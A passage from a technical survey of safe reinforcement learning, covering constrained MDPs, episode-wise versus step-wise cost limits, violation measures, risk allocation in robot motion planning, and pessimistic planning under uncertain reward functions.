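The usual model is the constrained MDP, which adds a cost function and a limit to an ordinary MDP. Each step brings a reward and also a cost c, which measures harm or the use of something scarce. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that respect the limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common ways to write the limit. To compare levels we need four limits, where C is the total cost of an episode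 and B is the most it should be:

- Every step: the cost of step h never exceeds a step limit b_h.
- The realised total of each episode: C never exceeds B.
- The expected total of each episode: E[C] ≤ B for the policy the agent uses in that episode.
- The average across episodes: the mean of E[C] over all episodes is at most B, even if the policy changes between them.

If the step limits add up to no more than B, each limit in the list implies all those below it but none of those above it. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* that step limits can be too strict. Their example is a drone, which may draw a lot of power for a moment as long as its battery lasts the whole flight.

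A step limit that changes during the episode avoids this problem. Suppose each step may cost at most what remains of the budget B. Costs are never negative, so the total exceeds B exactly when some step costs more than what remains, and the step limit is equivalent to a limit of B on the realised total. The agent has to track its total cost so far, as it did with the CVaR budget, and avoid states where every action costs more than the remaining budget.

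The difference between a realised and an expected total can be large. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent can repeatedly choose an action that brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or stop. If total damage may never exceed 5, the best policy takes the action five times and stops. If only the expected damage is limited to 5, the best policy without memory takes the action with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies earn an average reward of 5, but the second does more than 5 units of damage in about 33% of episodes and more than 10 in about 13%. An agent that kept track of its damage could avoid this variation, but it would earn no more reward under the expected limit by doing so.

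### When one episode pays for another

An agent that learns as it goes changes its policy between episodes, so researchers add up its violations over the whole learning period. The total depends on whether episodes under the limit can offset episodes over it. Suppose the limit is 10 and the policies' expected costs alternate between 0 and 20. After 100 episodes, the differences from the limit sum to 0, because each policy that is 10 under the limit offsets one that is 10 over. If only the excesses count, the violation is 50 × 10 = 500. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call the first measure weak and the second strong, and they call the offsetting error cancellation. They point out that driving too carefully in one episode doesn't make up for hitting a wall in the one before.

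Popular learning algorithms behave like this. Many of them have the agent maximize reward minus λ times cost, where λ is a weight that rises after an episode over the limit and falls after one under it. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 10, a fast policy has a reward of 20 and a cost of 20, and a slow policy has 0 for both. The fast policy is better if λ is below 1, and the slow one is better if λ is above 1. If λ starts at 0.95 and moves by 0.01 for each unit of difference from the limit, the agent drives fast, λ rises to 1.05, the agent drives slowly, λ falls back to 0.95, and the cycle repeats forever. Reward and cost both average 10, which is the best possible result under the limit, but half of the policies the agent uses have a cost of twice the limit.

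Müller and colleagues damp the oscillation by giving the agent a small bonus for choosing randomly and adding a term that pulls the penalty weight toward zero. The agent then settles close to a policy that chooses fast or slow with equal probability and has an expected cost of 10.

The next table compares this coin toss with two other ways of driving. Each episode has ten steps, fast driving costs 2 per step, and the limits are 1 per step and 10 per episode.

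| Excess over 100 episodes, if the limit applies to | Fast and slow policies alternate | One policy tosses a coin before each episode | One policy drives fast for five steps, then slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average across episodes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each episode's expected total | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Each episode's realised total | 500 | 500 on average | 0 |
| Each step | 500 | 500 on average | 500 |

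The coin-tossing policy has no violation under the strong measure, although about half of its episodes have a cost of 20, as they did when the policies alternated. The strong measure stops a low expected cost in one episode from offsetting a high one in another, but lucky runs can still offset unlucky ones under the same policy. Zuo, Wang and He (2026) argue for the strong measure in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* with the example of automated anesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. But a patient experiences the actual total, so a limit on the expected total protects that patient only if the policy's outcomes vary little or the designer sets the limit low enough to leave room for bad luck.

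### What learning algorithms guarantee

The strongest guarantees require a policy that the agent already knows to be strictly safe, meaning that its expected cost is below the limit with some room to spare. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, start from such a policy. Their algorithm estimates costs pessimistically, by adding a margin that shrinks as data accumulate, and estimates rewards optimistically, so that the agent has a reason to try new things. It works as follows:

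1. The agent uses the known policy until even the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost is below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit.
2. From then on, it considers every policy whose pessimistic cost is within the limit and uses the one with the highest optimistic reward.
3. After each episode it updates the estimates.

With high probability, no episode's expected total exceeds the limit. Regret, the reward lost over K episodes compared with the best policy within the limit, grows roughly as √K, so the average loss per episode roughly halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The main term of the regret bound is inversely proportional to the known policy's margin below the limit, so a policy that is only just safe helps little.

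The limit applies to the whole policy, but the algorithm adds its margin at every step, as if all the cost estimates could be too low at once. This makes the margin extremely conservative. Suppose a grid has 25 states, four actions and ten steps, each step costs at most 1, the limit is 5, and the known policy follows a fixed path that costs 3. At 95% confidence, the agent would have to repeat that path for about 220 million episodes before trying anything else. Anyone using the method would have to choose a much smaller margin and test it experimentally.

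Kitamura and colleagues extend the guarantee to linear MDPs, which may have too many states to list, provided that costs are also linear in the d features. Earlier methods for this setting either broke the limit or needed computation that grew as K^H for K episodes of H steps, which is 10³⁰ for 1,000 episodes of ten steps. The new method's computation doesn't depend on the number of states. The agent returns to its known safe policy only when it is too uncertain about that policy's cost, and the number of such returns grows only with the logarithm of K. "Episode-wise safety" in the title again refers to the expected total. Step limits may be stricter, but they are easier to learn under, since the regret bound here is d · H² times the one Kitamura and colleagues list for a method with step limits, or 1,000 times with ten features and ten steps.

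Solving for the best policy within a limit at every episode can take a lot of computation, so many researchers prefer algorithms that adjust a penalty for exceeding the limit. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first such algorithm with a strong-violation bound that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, K. The bound is on the order of √K, which implies that the share of episodes exceeding the limit by ε or more is at most on the order of 1/(ε√K). Leaving out constants, for ε = 0.1 the bound on this share is 10% for 10,000 episodes and 1% for a million. This guarantee is weaker than zero violation, and it too requires a known strictly safe policy.

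The guarantees weaken further if the agent knows only that a strictly safe policy exists. Liu, Zhou and colleagues have a second algorithm for this case, which tightens the limit early on and relaxes it as learning proceeds. Its total violation stays below a constant however long it runs, but only by the weak measure, under which later caution can offset early violations.

The 2024 algorithm by Müller and colleagues bounds the strong violation without a known safe policy, but according to Zuo and colleagues this bound grows as K^0.93 over K episodes. Halving the average violation per episode could then take about 20,000 times as many episodes. Zuo and colleagues' own algorithm keeps the strong violation nearly constant, apart from logarithmic factors. It also tightens the limit by a shrinking margin, but because no episode can offset another, the margin must not shrink faster than the estimation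 errors. This caution reduces reward. Regret grows as K^(5/6), so halving the average loss takes 64 times as many episodes instead of four times as many.

Cancellation can also distort the measurement of reward. In the driving example, the fast policy earns 10 more than the best policy within the limit, so its regret is −10, which could hide a loss of 10 elsewhere. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) shows that a policy can beat the best permitted one only by exceeding the limit, and by no more than the optimal Lagrange multiplier times the excess. In the example, the multiplier is 1 and the excess is 10. A bound on strong violation therefore also limits how much lost reward can be hidden.

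All of these guarantees concern expected totals. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, instead count the excess in every state the agent enters. The agent has to plan ahead to avoid unsafe states, because a car going too fast near a wall may already be unable to stop in time. Their algorithm works backward from the last step and marks a state as potentially unsafe if every available action could lead to a state it has already marked. It then chooses only among actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

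The agent starts by treating everything as safe and learns which states and transitions are dangerous by encountering them. Over T steps in a problem with S states, the total violation grows roughly as √(ST), and Xiong and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by a clear margin, the total violation stays bounded however long the agent runs.

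The marking rule does not account for how likely a transition is. A one-in-a-billion chance of reaching an unsafe state rules out an action just as a 50% chance does, so in many real settings the rule would exclude every action. Xiong and colleagues have to assume that at least one policy never enters an unsafe state. An agent that must act where some risk is unavoidable needs a limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

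### Why some prior knowledge is necessary

Xiong and colleagues note that zero violation is impossible for an agent that knows nothing at the start. For example, an agent might face three identical buttons, one with a cost of 0 and two with a cost of 20, under an expected cost limit of 10. Whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the buttons, at least one button gets a third or less. If that is the safe one, the expected cost is at least 13.3. Always pressing the safe button would satisfy the limit, but the agent cannot know which button that is in the first episode. With only two buttons, one of them safe, choosing between them with equal probability would keep the expected cost at 10, though the realised cost would still be 20 half the time.

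The missing knowledge could be, for example, a safe policy, a safe action for every state, or a simulator in which crashes do no harm. How much a known safe policy helps depends on the limit. Suppose the safe policy causes 6 units of harm per episode and an untried one causes at most 20. If expected harm may not exceed 10, the agent can try the new policy with probability 2/7, because expected harm is then at most 6 × 5/7 + 20 × 2/7 = 10. The known policy permits this exploration only because the limit allows some episodes with 20 units of harm.

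Under a limit on the realised total, the agent couldn't try the new policy for a whole episode even once. It could at most try a single unfamiliar action, if it knows how to return to safety afterward. If one step costs at most 2 and returning never costs more than 6, the agent can try the action as long as its total cost so far is at most 2. The agent must therefore know the highest possible cost of returning from any state the action might lead to, which is much more information than one policy's average cost.

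### Splitting one risk limit across steps

For harms such as collisions, designers often limit the probability that any occur during an episode. Control engineers call this limit a joint chance constraint. It is hard to handle directly because it involves all the steps together, so planners usually replace it with a sum of terms, one for each step.

One replacement is an ordinary cost limit. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the expected total cost is the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues note that this is never less than the probability of having any, so keeping the expected number at 0.01 keeps the probability at 1% or below. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the two limits are not equivalent. A robot with a 0.5% chance of getting stuck against a wall for ten steps meets the 1% limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps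 is 0.05, which exceeds the 0.01 limit.

A cost limit on the average step can easily be too loose. Over 100 steps, a policy with exactly one unsafe step in every episode still meets a requirement that 99% of steps be safe on average. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) shows that this kind of requirement is necessary but not sufficient for safety over the whole episode, and that adding a suitable margin makes it sufficient. In this example, guaranteeing at most a 1% risk of any unsafe step in an episode would require 99.99% of steps to be safe on average.

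The other common replacement gives each step its own limit. By the union bound (Boole's inequality), the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) states the resulting rule that a plan respects the total limit if the risks allowed at its steps add up to no more than that limit. The simplest choice is uniform allocation, which divides a 1% limit over 100 steps into a limit of 0.01% per step.

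Whether this is overcautious depends on how the failures are related. If they are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.995%, which is just under the limit. If they always occur together, for example because one error in the map puts a wall in the wrong place for the whole run, the total risk is only 0.01%, a hundredth of the limit.

The union bound is loosest when the same cause produces failures at many steps, because a collision needs to count only once and the bound counts every step that fails. Penalties on estimated rewards showed the opposite pattern, since they were exact for perfectly correlated errors and too large for independent ones.

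The hundredfold excess makes the robot keep about 60% more distance than necessary. With normally distributed position errors, a planner needs a clearance of about 2.3 standard deviations to keep the risk at one step to 1%, and 3.7 to keep it to 0.01%. The extra distance may not matter in an open field, but it can make a doorway impassable. The clearance also depends on how finely the planner divides time, even if the robot and its surroundings stay the same. With ten times as many steps over the same period, the limit on each step's risk falls to 0.001% and the clearance rises to 4.3 standard deviations.

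Uniform allocation is also wasteful when danger is concentrated in a few places. If only ten of the 100 steps pass near an obstacle, each of those could be allowed a risk of nearly 0.1% and the other 90 almost none, which lowers the clearance required near the obstacle from 3.7 to about 3.1 standard deviations. Iterative risk allocation, which Ono and Williams proposed in 2008, finds such a division by trial. It plans with equal limits, moves unused risk from steps that are far from their limits to steps where the limit forces a detour, and plans again.

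Dai, Hofmann and Williams (2019), in *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots*, build on this idea to plan the motion of robot arms, reallocating risk before and during the movement. *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) still divides part of its risk budget uniformly, despite the added caution, because the planner then has fewer quantities to optimize and the problem stays convex. Reallocation uses the total risk budget better, but the planner still adds up the risks as if failures never coincided.

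### How cautious the planners turn out to be

de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision*, measured the effect with a simulated robot among pedestrians. The robot planned four seconds ahead in 20 steps and was supposed to keep the collision risk of each plan below 5%. Three versions of a standard planner limited the risk for each step and pedestrian separately. The researchers' own planner applied a single 5% limit to the whole plan. The table gives the results with eight pedestrians.

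| Limit | Highest collision risk of any plan | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for each step and pedestrian | 23.1% | 11.8 s |
| 0.25% each (5% split over 20 steps) | 1.4% | 16.1 s |
| 0.03% each (5% split over 20 steps and 8 pedestrians) | 0.16% | 18.3 s |
| 5% for the whole plan | 1.28% | 15.6 s |

Without a split, the standard planner far exceeded the 5% risk limit. Of the three options, only the full split guarantees that limit. With it, the planner used about a thirtieth of the permitted risk and took 17% longer than the whole-plan method. Splitting over steps alone worked almost as well as the whole-plan method, but the union bound then guarantees only that the risk is at most 40%.

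A joint limit on the whole plan helps mainly in crowds. In a simpler test with four pedestrians, the planner that used one had no advantage and took slightly longer than the planner that split the limit over steps. The robot replans 20 times a second and carries out only the beginning of each plan, and separate limits are fairly accurate for the next few steps.

The whole-plan method draws random samples of the future, each containing the paths of all the pedestrians for the full four seconds. It then looks for a plan that avoids a collision in every sample except a few that it may discard. A sample in which a pedestrian would touch the robot at several steps counts as one failure, so the method avoids double counting without modeling how the failures are related. The proof of safety depends on how many samples constrain the plan. If nine or fewer do, 1,237 samples are enough for a 5% limit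 at 99% confidence. If more do, the robot uses an earlier solution or slows down.

This method is still cautious, since its riskiest plan used only about a quarter of the permitted 5% risk. Lower limits need more samples, and de Groot and colleagues warn that the method may require too much computation at limits of 0.5% or below. A designer who wants a risk limit of one in a million therefore can't simply switch from a split limit to this kind of sampling.

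Caution can slow the robot or stop it completely. If the planner overestimates the risk at later steps, it may find no acceptable path, and the robot freezes. Freezing isn't always safe. In a harder simulation, pedestrians could suddenly turn and cross the robot's path. When one did, the predictions changed, the planner found no solution, and the robot stopped and was sometimes hit. The whole-plan method had three collisions, while the standard planner had six with the limit split over steps and none with the full split. These counts are too small to settle which method is safer. Average times were 18.0 seconds for the whole-plan method and 18.6 for the full split, so the extra caution added little time in this test. However, computing each plan took an average of 148 milliseconds with the full split and 29 with the whole-plan method, and the robot needed a new plan every 50 milliseconds.

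Some of the caution in such planners comes from inaccurate risk estimates rather than from splitting the total limit across steps. *Tight Collision Probability for UAV Motion Planning in Uncertain Environment* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) kept a uniform split for its drones but calculated the risk at each step more accurately. In a test with a total limit of 40%, its plan had a summed risk of 40%, compared with 5% for a planner that used a common approximation. The more accurate estimates recovered most of the unused risk without changing the level at which risk was limited.

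The same researchers then simulated flights among 20 pedestrians with a risk limit of 20%. Their planner had a summed risk of 18% and avoided collisions in 96% of missions. A more cautious planner had a summed risk of 1.6% but avoided collisions in only 90%, so a lower calculated risk did not mean fewer collisions. A third planner had a summed risk of 350%, which shows that adding up the risk of each step can give a total far above any possible probability.

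Other methods try to calculate the risk of the whole path directly. The exact probability of a safe run is the product of each step's chance of avoiding a collision, given no earlier collision. If failures always coincide, the first step accounts for all the risk. De Groot and colleagues describe an earlier method based on this formula, but it works only for normally distributed errors. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) treats collisions as random events whose rate changes continuously along the path, so its estimate does not depend on the number of time steps. The paper reports less caution than with the union bound.

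Even a limit on the whole plan covers only the duration of that plan. A five-minute trip contains 75 four-second stretches. If each had an independent 5% risk of collision, the robot would crash on about 98% of trips. The real figure would be far lower, because the robot corrects its course many times a second and its plans rarely use the full 5%, but the guarantee doesn't cover the trip. To limit the risk of the trip to 5%, a designer would have to divide that 5% among the plans, and would then face the same choice between splitting and joint limits over a longer period.

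## Uncertain objectives: the worst reward function per step, per trajectory or per policy

A safety limit protects only against the harms its designer thought to count. Reward functions have the same weakness, because an agent that maximizes the written reward will ignore whatever the designer left out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore propose that the agent treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The agent then plans with a set of reward functions that fit this evidence, and someone has to decide whether the worst one is chosen at each step, once per trajectory or once per policy.

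### A written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer had a training environment in mind and chose a reward that leads to good behavior there. Each reward function is a weighted sum w · φ, where φ counts features of a path, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and w holds the weight of each feature. Let φ̃ be the average feature counts of the behavior that the written reward produces in training. The probability that the designer intended w is then

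P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the prior probability and β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, so w gains credibility only if the training behavior was good compared with the alternatives. Computing Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead estimate it from a sample of alternatives, or treat the training behavior as if the designer had demonstrated it β times.

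If the training environment contained no lava, every weight on lava would have led to the same behavior there. The written reward then gives no evidence about the true weight on lava, so the agent stays as unsure about it as before.

The researchers tested this in Lavaland, a simulated grid in which a robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also contained 5% lava. Robots that optimized the reward as written touched lava much more often than robots that inferred a range of possible rewards and planned for a bad one. In another version, the robot had two sensors whose readings always matched in training, but in testing one sensor classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. The robot that planned for a bad reward went to a target that both sensors recognized.

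In harder versions, the robot received 50 noisy measurements per cell instead of terrain labels. Inverse reward design still worked well when the designer based the reward directly on the measurements. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on the familiar terrains, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

### One worst reward for the path or one for each step

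To plan for a bad case, the robot draws a sample W of weight vectors from its posterior, the probability distribution that results from the evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two ways to use the sample. A robot can choose the path ξ that does best under whichever sampled reward is worst for the whole path:

ξ* = argmax_ξ min_{w ∈ W} w · φ(ξ).

Or it can look for the worst sampled reward separately in each state along the path:

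ξ* = argmax_ξ Σ_{s ∈ ξ} min_{w ∈ W} w · φ(s).

The first rule is both per-episode and per-policy pessimism, since the two give the same result when the robot follows a single known path. The second rule is per-step pessimism.

The researchers compared several planning methods before their main experiment. The choice between the per-step and whole-path rules, which they call min-granularity, had the largest effect, and the per-step rule was substantially more robust. They suspect this was because they sampled few reward functions. The per-step rule only needs each dangerous terrain to look bad under some sampled reward, while the whole-path rule needs a single sampled reward under which all of them look bad.

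This effect can be strong. Suppose each of five unfamiliar terrains is independently harmful under half of the plausible reward functions. With ten sampled reward functions, there is a 99.5% chance that every terrain is harmful under at least one of them. The chance that at least one of the ten makes all five terrains harmful is only 27%, and raising it to 99% takes about 145 samples. A robot with few samples will therefore tend to overrate a path that crosses all five.

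This explanation is still a hypothesis. One could test it directly by enlarging the sample and checking whether the gap between the rules closes. Lava was the only unfamiliar terrain in Lavaland, so one sampled reward with a very bad weight on lava might have been enough to make the whole-path robot avoid it. The main experiment also measured only the share of runs that touched lava. If the earlier comparison used the same measure, it did not penalize detours, which favored the more cautious rule.

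If the explanation is right, it is mainly a reason to improve inference. The per-step rule in effect adds reward functions to the sample by combining weights from those already in it. When the weights of different terrains are independent, these combinations are plausible, and the rule fills gaps in the sample with little computation.

But the evidence sometimes constrains weights jointly. In the version with two sensors, training reveals only the sum of their weights for the target. Suppose the sum is 1 and neither weight can be negative. A path crosses one cell that only the first sensor registers as a target and another that only the second does. The path is worth 1 however the sum is divided between the sensors, but the per-step rule can score it as low as 0. A larger sample only brings the score closer to 0.

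Methods for inferring rewards have improved since 2017. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a distribution over rewards from demonstrations, and in a small grid its estimate closely matched a reference method that samples from the exact distribution. One tile in the grid had an unknown reward. When the agent planned with average rewards, it cut through the tile, which scored 8.0, rather than going around, which scored 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations from the rewards lowered the shortcut's score to 2.7, and the agent went around. We can't tell from this experiment whether pessimism works better per step, per trajectory or per policy, because with only one unknown tile the opponent has no other uncertain rewards to combine with it.

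### Why rewards need a reference point

Grand-Clément notes that, for a single reward function, adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by a positive number does not change which policy is best. We therefore cannot infer the zero point or scale of a person's rewards from watching them act optimally. Pessimistic comparisons depend on both, because they compare returns under different hypotheses about the reward function.

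Suppose option 1 gives a reward of 10 under hypothesis 1 and 1 under hypothesis 2, while option 2 gives 8 and 2. The table shows the worst case for each option after subtracting a reference value under each hypothesis.

| Reference point | Worst case for option 1 | Worst case for option 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, as written | 1 | 2 | Option 2 |
| What option 1 pays | 0 | −2 | Option 1 |
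| What option 2 pays | −1 | 0 | Option 2 |
| What the better option pays | −1 | −2 | Option 1 |

An agent that averages over the hypotheses is unaffected, because the subtraction lowers both options' averages equally. A pessimist favors whichever option serves as the reference and switches only to an option that is better under every hypothesis. The pessimist's choice also depends on the units of reward. If we multiply all the rewards under hypothesis 2 by ten, the worst cases in the original example become 10 and 8, and the pessimist switches to option 1.

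Per-step pessimism is also sensitive to when each reward is recorded. Suppose a delivery uses fuel worth 4 and earns 6 under one hypothesis, and uses fuel worth 1 and earns 3 under the other. The profit is 2 either way. The per-step agent combines the higher fuel cost with the lower earnings, gets −1 and doesn't make the delivery. If the designer records the whole profit on arrival, the same agent gets 2 and makes the delivery. Per-episode and per-policy pessimism give 2 in both cases, since they use only the total under each hypothesis.

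Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- The initial state counts as zero under every hypothesis. A robot that is very unsure then tends to stay where it is.
- The average feature counts from training count as zero, so an unsure robot tries to repeat what it would have experienced there.
- The robot subtracts c(w) = log ∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ, where the integral covers all paths. This corrects for the total amount of reward available under w.

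The training average worked best. The researchers think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so they usually contained a path similar to those seen in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. For example, staying put is a sensible default for a robot on a lawn but dangerous for a car on a motorway.

The log term is a smoothed version of the highest reward any path can achieve under w. Subtracting the exact maximum instead gives regret, which uses the reference point in the last row of the table. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) recommends the policy whose largest regret across all possible reward functions is smallest. Regret compares a policy with the best policy under each reward function, so nobody has to choose a zero for the rewards, although their units still matter.

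### A linear program for the whole policy

With uncertain transition probabilities, per-policy pessimism is NP-hard unless the uncertainty set has a special shape. Uncertain rewards are much easier to handle because a policy's state-action frequencies μ(s, a) don't depend on the rewards. The return, the sum of μ(s, a) · r(s, a), is therefore linear in r for a given policy and linear in μ for a given reward function.

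For a finite list of reward functions r₁, …, r_K, Grand-Clément shows that the agent can find its best policy by solving a linear program:

maximize t, subject to

t ≤ Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) · r_k(s, a) for every hypothesis k,

Σ_a μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ · Σ_{s,a} P(s, a, s′) · μ(s, a) for every state s′,

μ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

The first condition makes t the lowest return across the hypotheses. The second ensures that some policy can produce the frequencies by requiring that the agent be in each state only as often as it starts there, with probability p₀, or arrives from elsewhere. Under the policy given by the solution, the agent takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) divided by the sum of μ(s, ·) over all actions.

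The set of reward functions need not be rectangular. Sets described by linear constraints also lead to a linear program, and many other convex sets are manageable. The best policy needs no memory if the agent can't see the rewards, because every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same state-action frequencies.

When the list of hypotheses is finite, the same program can handle regret if we subtract each hypothesis's best return from the right-hand side of its condition. For sets described by constraints, finding the policy with the smallest maximum regret is intractable in general. Oh and Kim (2012) look for faster methods in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*.

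When the set of rewards ℛ is convex and compact (closed and bounded), a duality result also holds:

max_π min_{r ∈ ℛ} R(π, r) = min_{r ∈ ℛ} max_π R(π, r).

For one reward function in the set, the best achievable return equals the pessimist's guarantee. If the set is a finite list, its mixtures must be added for this to hold. Adding them leaves the guarantee unchanged because the return under a mixture is an average of the returns under its parts. But the agent may not achieve the guarantee by simply maximizing that reward function. Suppose one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the agent doesn't know which. The least favorable reward function is a mixture that gives 0.5 for both. Always taking the first action is optimal for this mixture but earns nothing if the second action is the good one.

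Working backward and taking the minimum at each state fails for rewards, as it did for transition probabilities. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* that this method instead solves the problem for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the original set.

They also show what the correct calculation does when the rewards lie within a total distance α of an estimate r₀, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. The worst-case return of a policy is then

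R(π, r₀) − α · √(Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a)²).

The opponent lowers rewards most where the agent spends most of its time. With γ = 0.9, the frequencies sum to 10. A policy that repeats one action in one state forever has a penalty of 10α, while one that divides its time evenly among 100 state-action pairs has a penalty of α. If each reward could instead fall by α independently, every policy would have a penalty of 10α, and pessimism wouldn't affect which policy is chosen.

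Gadot and colleagues trained policies with each kind of set on a small test problem and evaluated them under 1,000 reward functions with correlated errors. The policy trained with the shared limit did better on average in the worst 5% of cases, and its results depended less on the chosen α. The errors came from a single joint distribution, the situation the shared limit is meant for.

Without a rectangular set, the best policy may depend on where the agent starts. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, a robot is equally likely to be sent to either of two sites. Its work at site 1 is worth 1 − t, where t is an unknown number between 0 and 1. At site 2 it can do nothing, for 0, or take a job worth 2t − 1. If it takes the job half the time when sent to site 2, its expected reward is 0.25 for every t, because the job's value rises with t as site 1's falls. But a robot that reconsiders at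 site 2 will turn the job down, because it could be worth −1. If it always does so, its worst-case expected reward before it is sent falls to 0. As with the bets on the urn, the robot must commit to its plan to keep the hedge.

### Average over the worst few per cent

Taking the minimum over a random sample has a drawback at every level. The more reward functions the robot samples, the lower the minimum is likely to be. The sample size is normally a matter of computing time, but here it also controls how cautious the robot is.

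Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, avoid this by using CVaR. They draw reward functions from the posterior, calculate the policy's expected return under each one and average the worst few per cent. More samples then make the estimate more accurate instead of more pessimistic. The agent maximizes

λ · (average return) + (1 − λ) · (CVaR of the return),

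where λ = 1 ignores risk and λ = 0 considers only the worst cases.

Optimizing CVaR at the 5% level is equivalent to planning against an opponent who can multiply the probability of any sampled reward function by up to 20. This is per-policy pessimism over a set of averaged reward functions, so the problem is again a linear program and needs no rectangular set. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and actions and to unknown dynamics.

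One of their experiments shows how much the reference point matters even when the level is fixed. The agent saw a demonstration that stayed on white cells and avoided red ones, but it didn't know how bad red was. It then had to reach the exit from places the demonstration hadn't covered. When the agent considered only the worst 5% of absolute returns, it took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might be bad too and a short path limited that risk. When it measured its return relative to the demonstrator's, it avoided red completely. The demonstrator had visited only white cells, so the agent could fall furthest behind by entering a red cell if red turned out to be terrible.

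Both versions clearly outperformed two earlier methods, one that ignored risk and one that assumed the worst case. Brown and colleagues measured performance with the same posterior their agent had optimized for, so the comparison doesn't test whether that posterior was accurate.

The nested risk measure of Lin and colleagues, which *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses, is a per-step alternative here too. If the two hypotheses in the delivery example are equally likely and the agent learns nothing on the way, CVaR at level one half gives the delivery a value of 2 when applied once and −1 when applied at each step.

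### Hedging by coin toss

The linear program often produces a policy that randomizes. Deterministic policies lie at the corners of the set of possible frequencies, but the minimum of several linear functions can peak between corners. Brown and colleagues found this in a problem about replacing parts in a factory's machines. Replacing a part is expensive, while leaving it in place usually costs little but occasionally costs a great deal. The policy optimized without regard to risk never replaced anything. The policy optimized only for the worst 1% of cases replaced parts with some probability in the second and third of four stages of wear, and always in the fourth.

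Such a hedge is only guaranteed on average, which matters less when the agent makes many choices. In a factory with thousands of machines, replacing parts with probability 40% means replacing them in about 40% of the machines, so the result is close to the average. An agent that repeatedly chooses between the two actions described above can hedge without randomizing. With γ = 0.9, tossing a fair coin at every step gives an expected return of 5 under either hypothesis. Alternating between the actions gives 5.26 under one hypothesis and 4.74 under the other, and a more carefully chosen fixed schedule gives 5 under both in every run.

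A single irreversible choice is different. If the agent tosses a coin once to choose between AA and BB and sticks with the result, it gets 10 or 0, and half of the time it pursues the wrong goal throughout.

Whether the toss is acceptable depends on who bears the loss. If a surgeon doesn't know which of two outcomes a patient prefers, the patient will want the surgeon to ask rather than toss a coin. If nobody can ask and there is no middle option, choosing an operation without a toss is no safer, because it has the same two possible outcomes and doesn't guarantee even a 50% chance of the right one. The coin toss is therefore defensible as a last resort, but the linear program will also recommend it when waiting or asking is possible, unless the designer includes these among the actions.

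### Learning which reward is true

The guarantee of 5 assumes that the agent never sees its rewards. If it does, it can toss a coin for the first step and learn from the result which action pays. As Grand-Clément calculates, its expected return is then

1/2 + γ/(1 − γ) = 0.5 + 9 = 9.5

under either hypothesis, out of a possible 10.

The improvement in the guarantee disappears if the true reward may also be a mixture, with the first action giving a reward of θ and the second 1 − θ for any θ between 0 and 1. At θ = 0.5, as at p = 0.5 in the example with the good and bad states, there is nothing to learn, and every policy gets exactly 5. More generally, Grand-Clément shows that for convex sets, seeing the rewards never improves the best guarantee.

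An agent that considers only the worst case then has no reason to learn, although learning would have no downside. The table compares the two policies.

| Policy | Guarantee if θ is 0 or 1 | Guarantee if θ can be anything from 0 to 1 | Largest regret in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at every step | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Toss once, then repeat whichever action pays more | 9.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

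The learner does at least as well for every θ and better for almost all of them. A designer can make the agent prefer it by using average performance to break ties, or by using regret instead of the plain worst case. Regret works because no policy could have done better at θ = 0.5, so that value no longer counts as a bad case.

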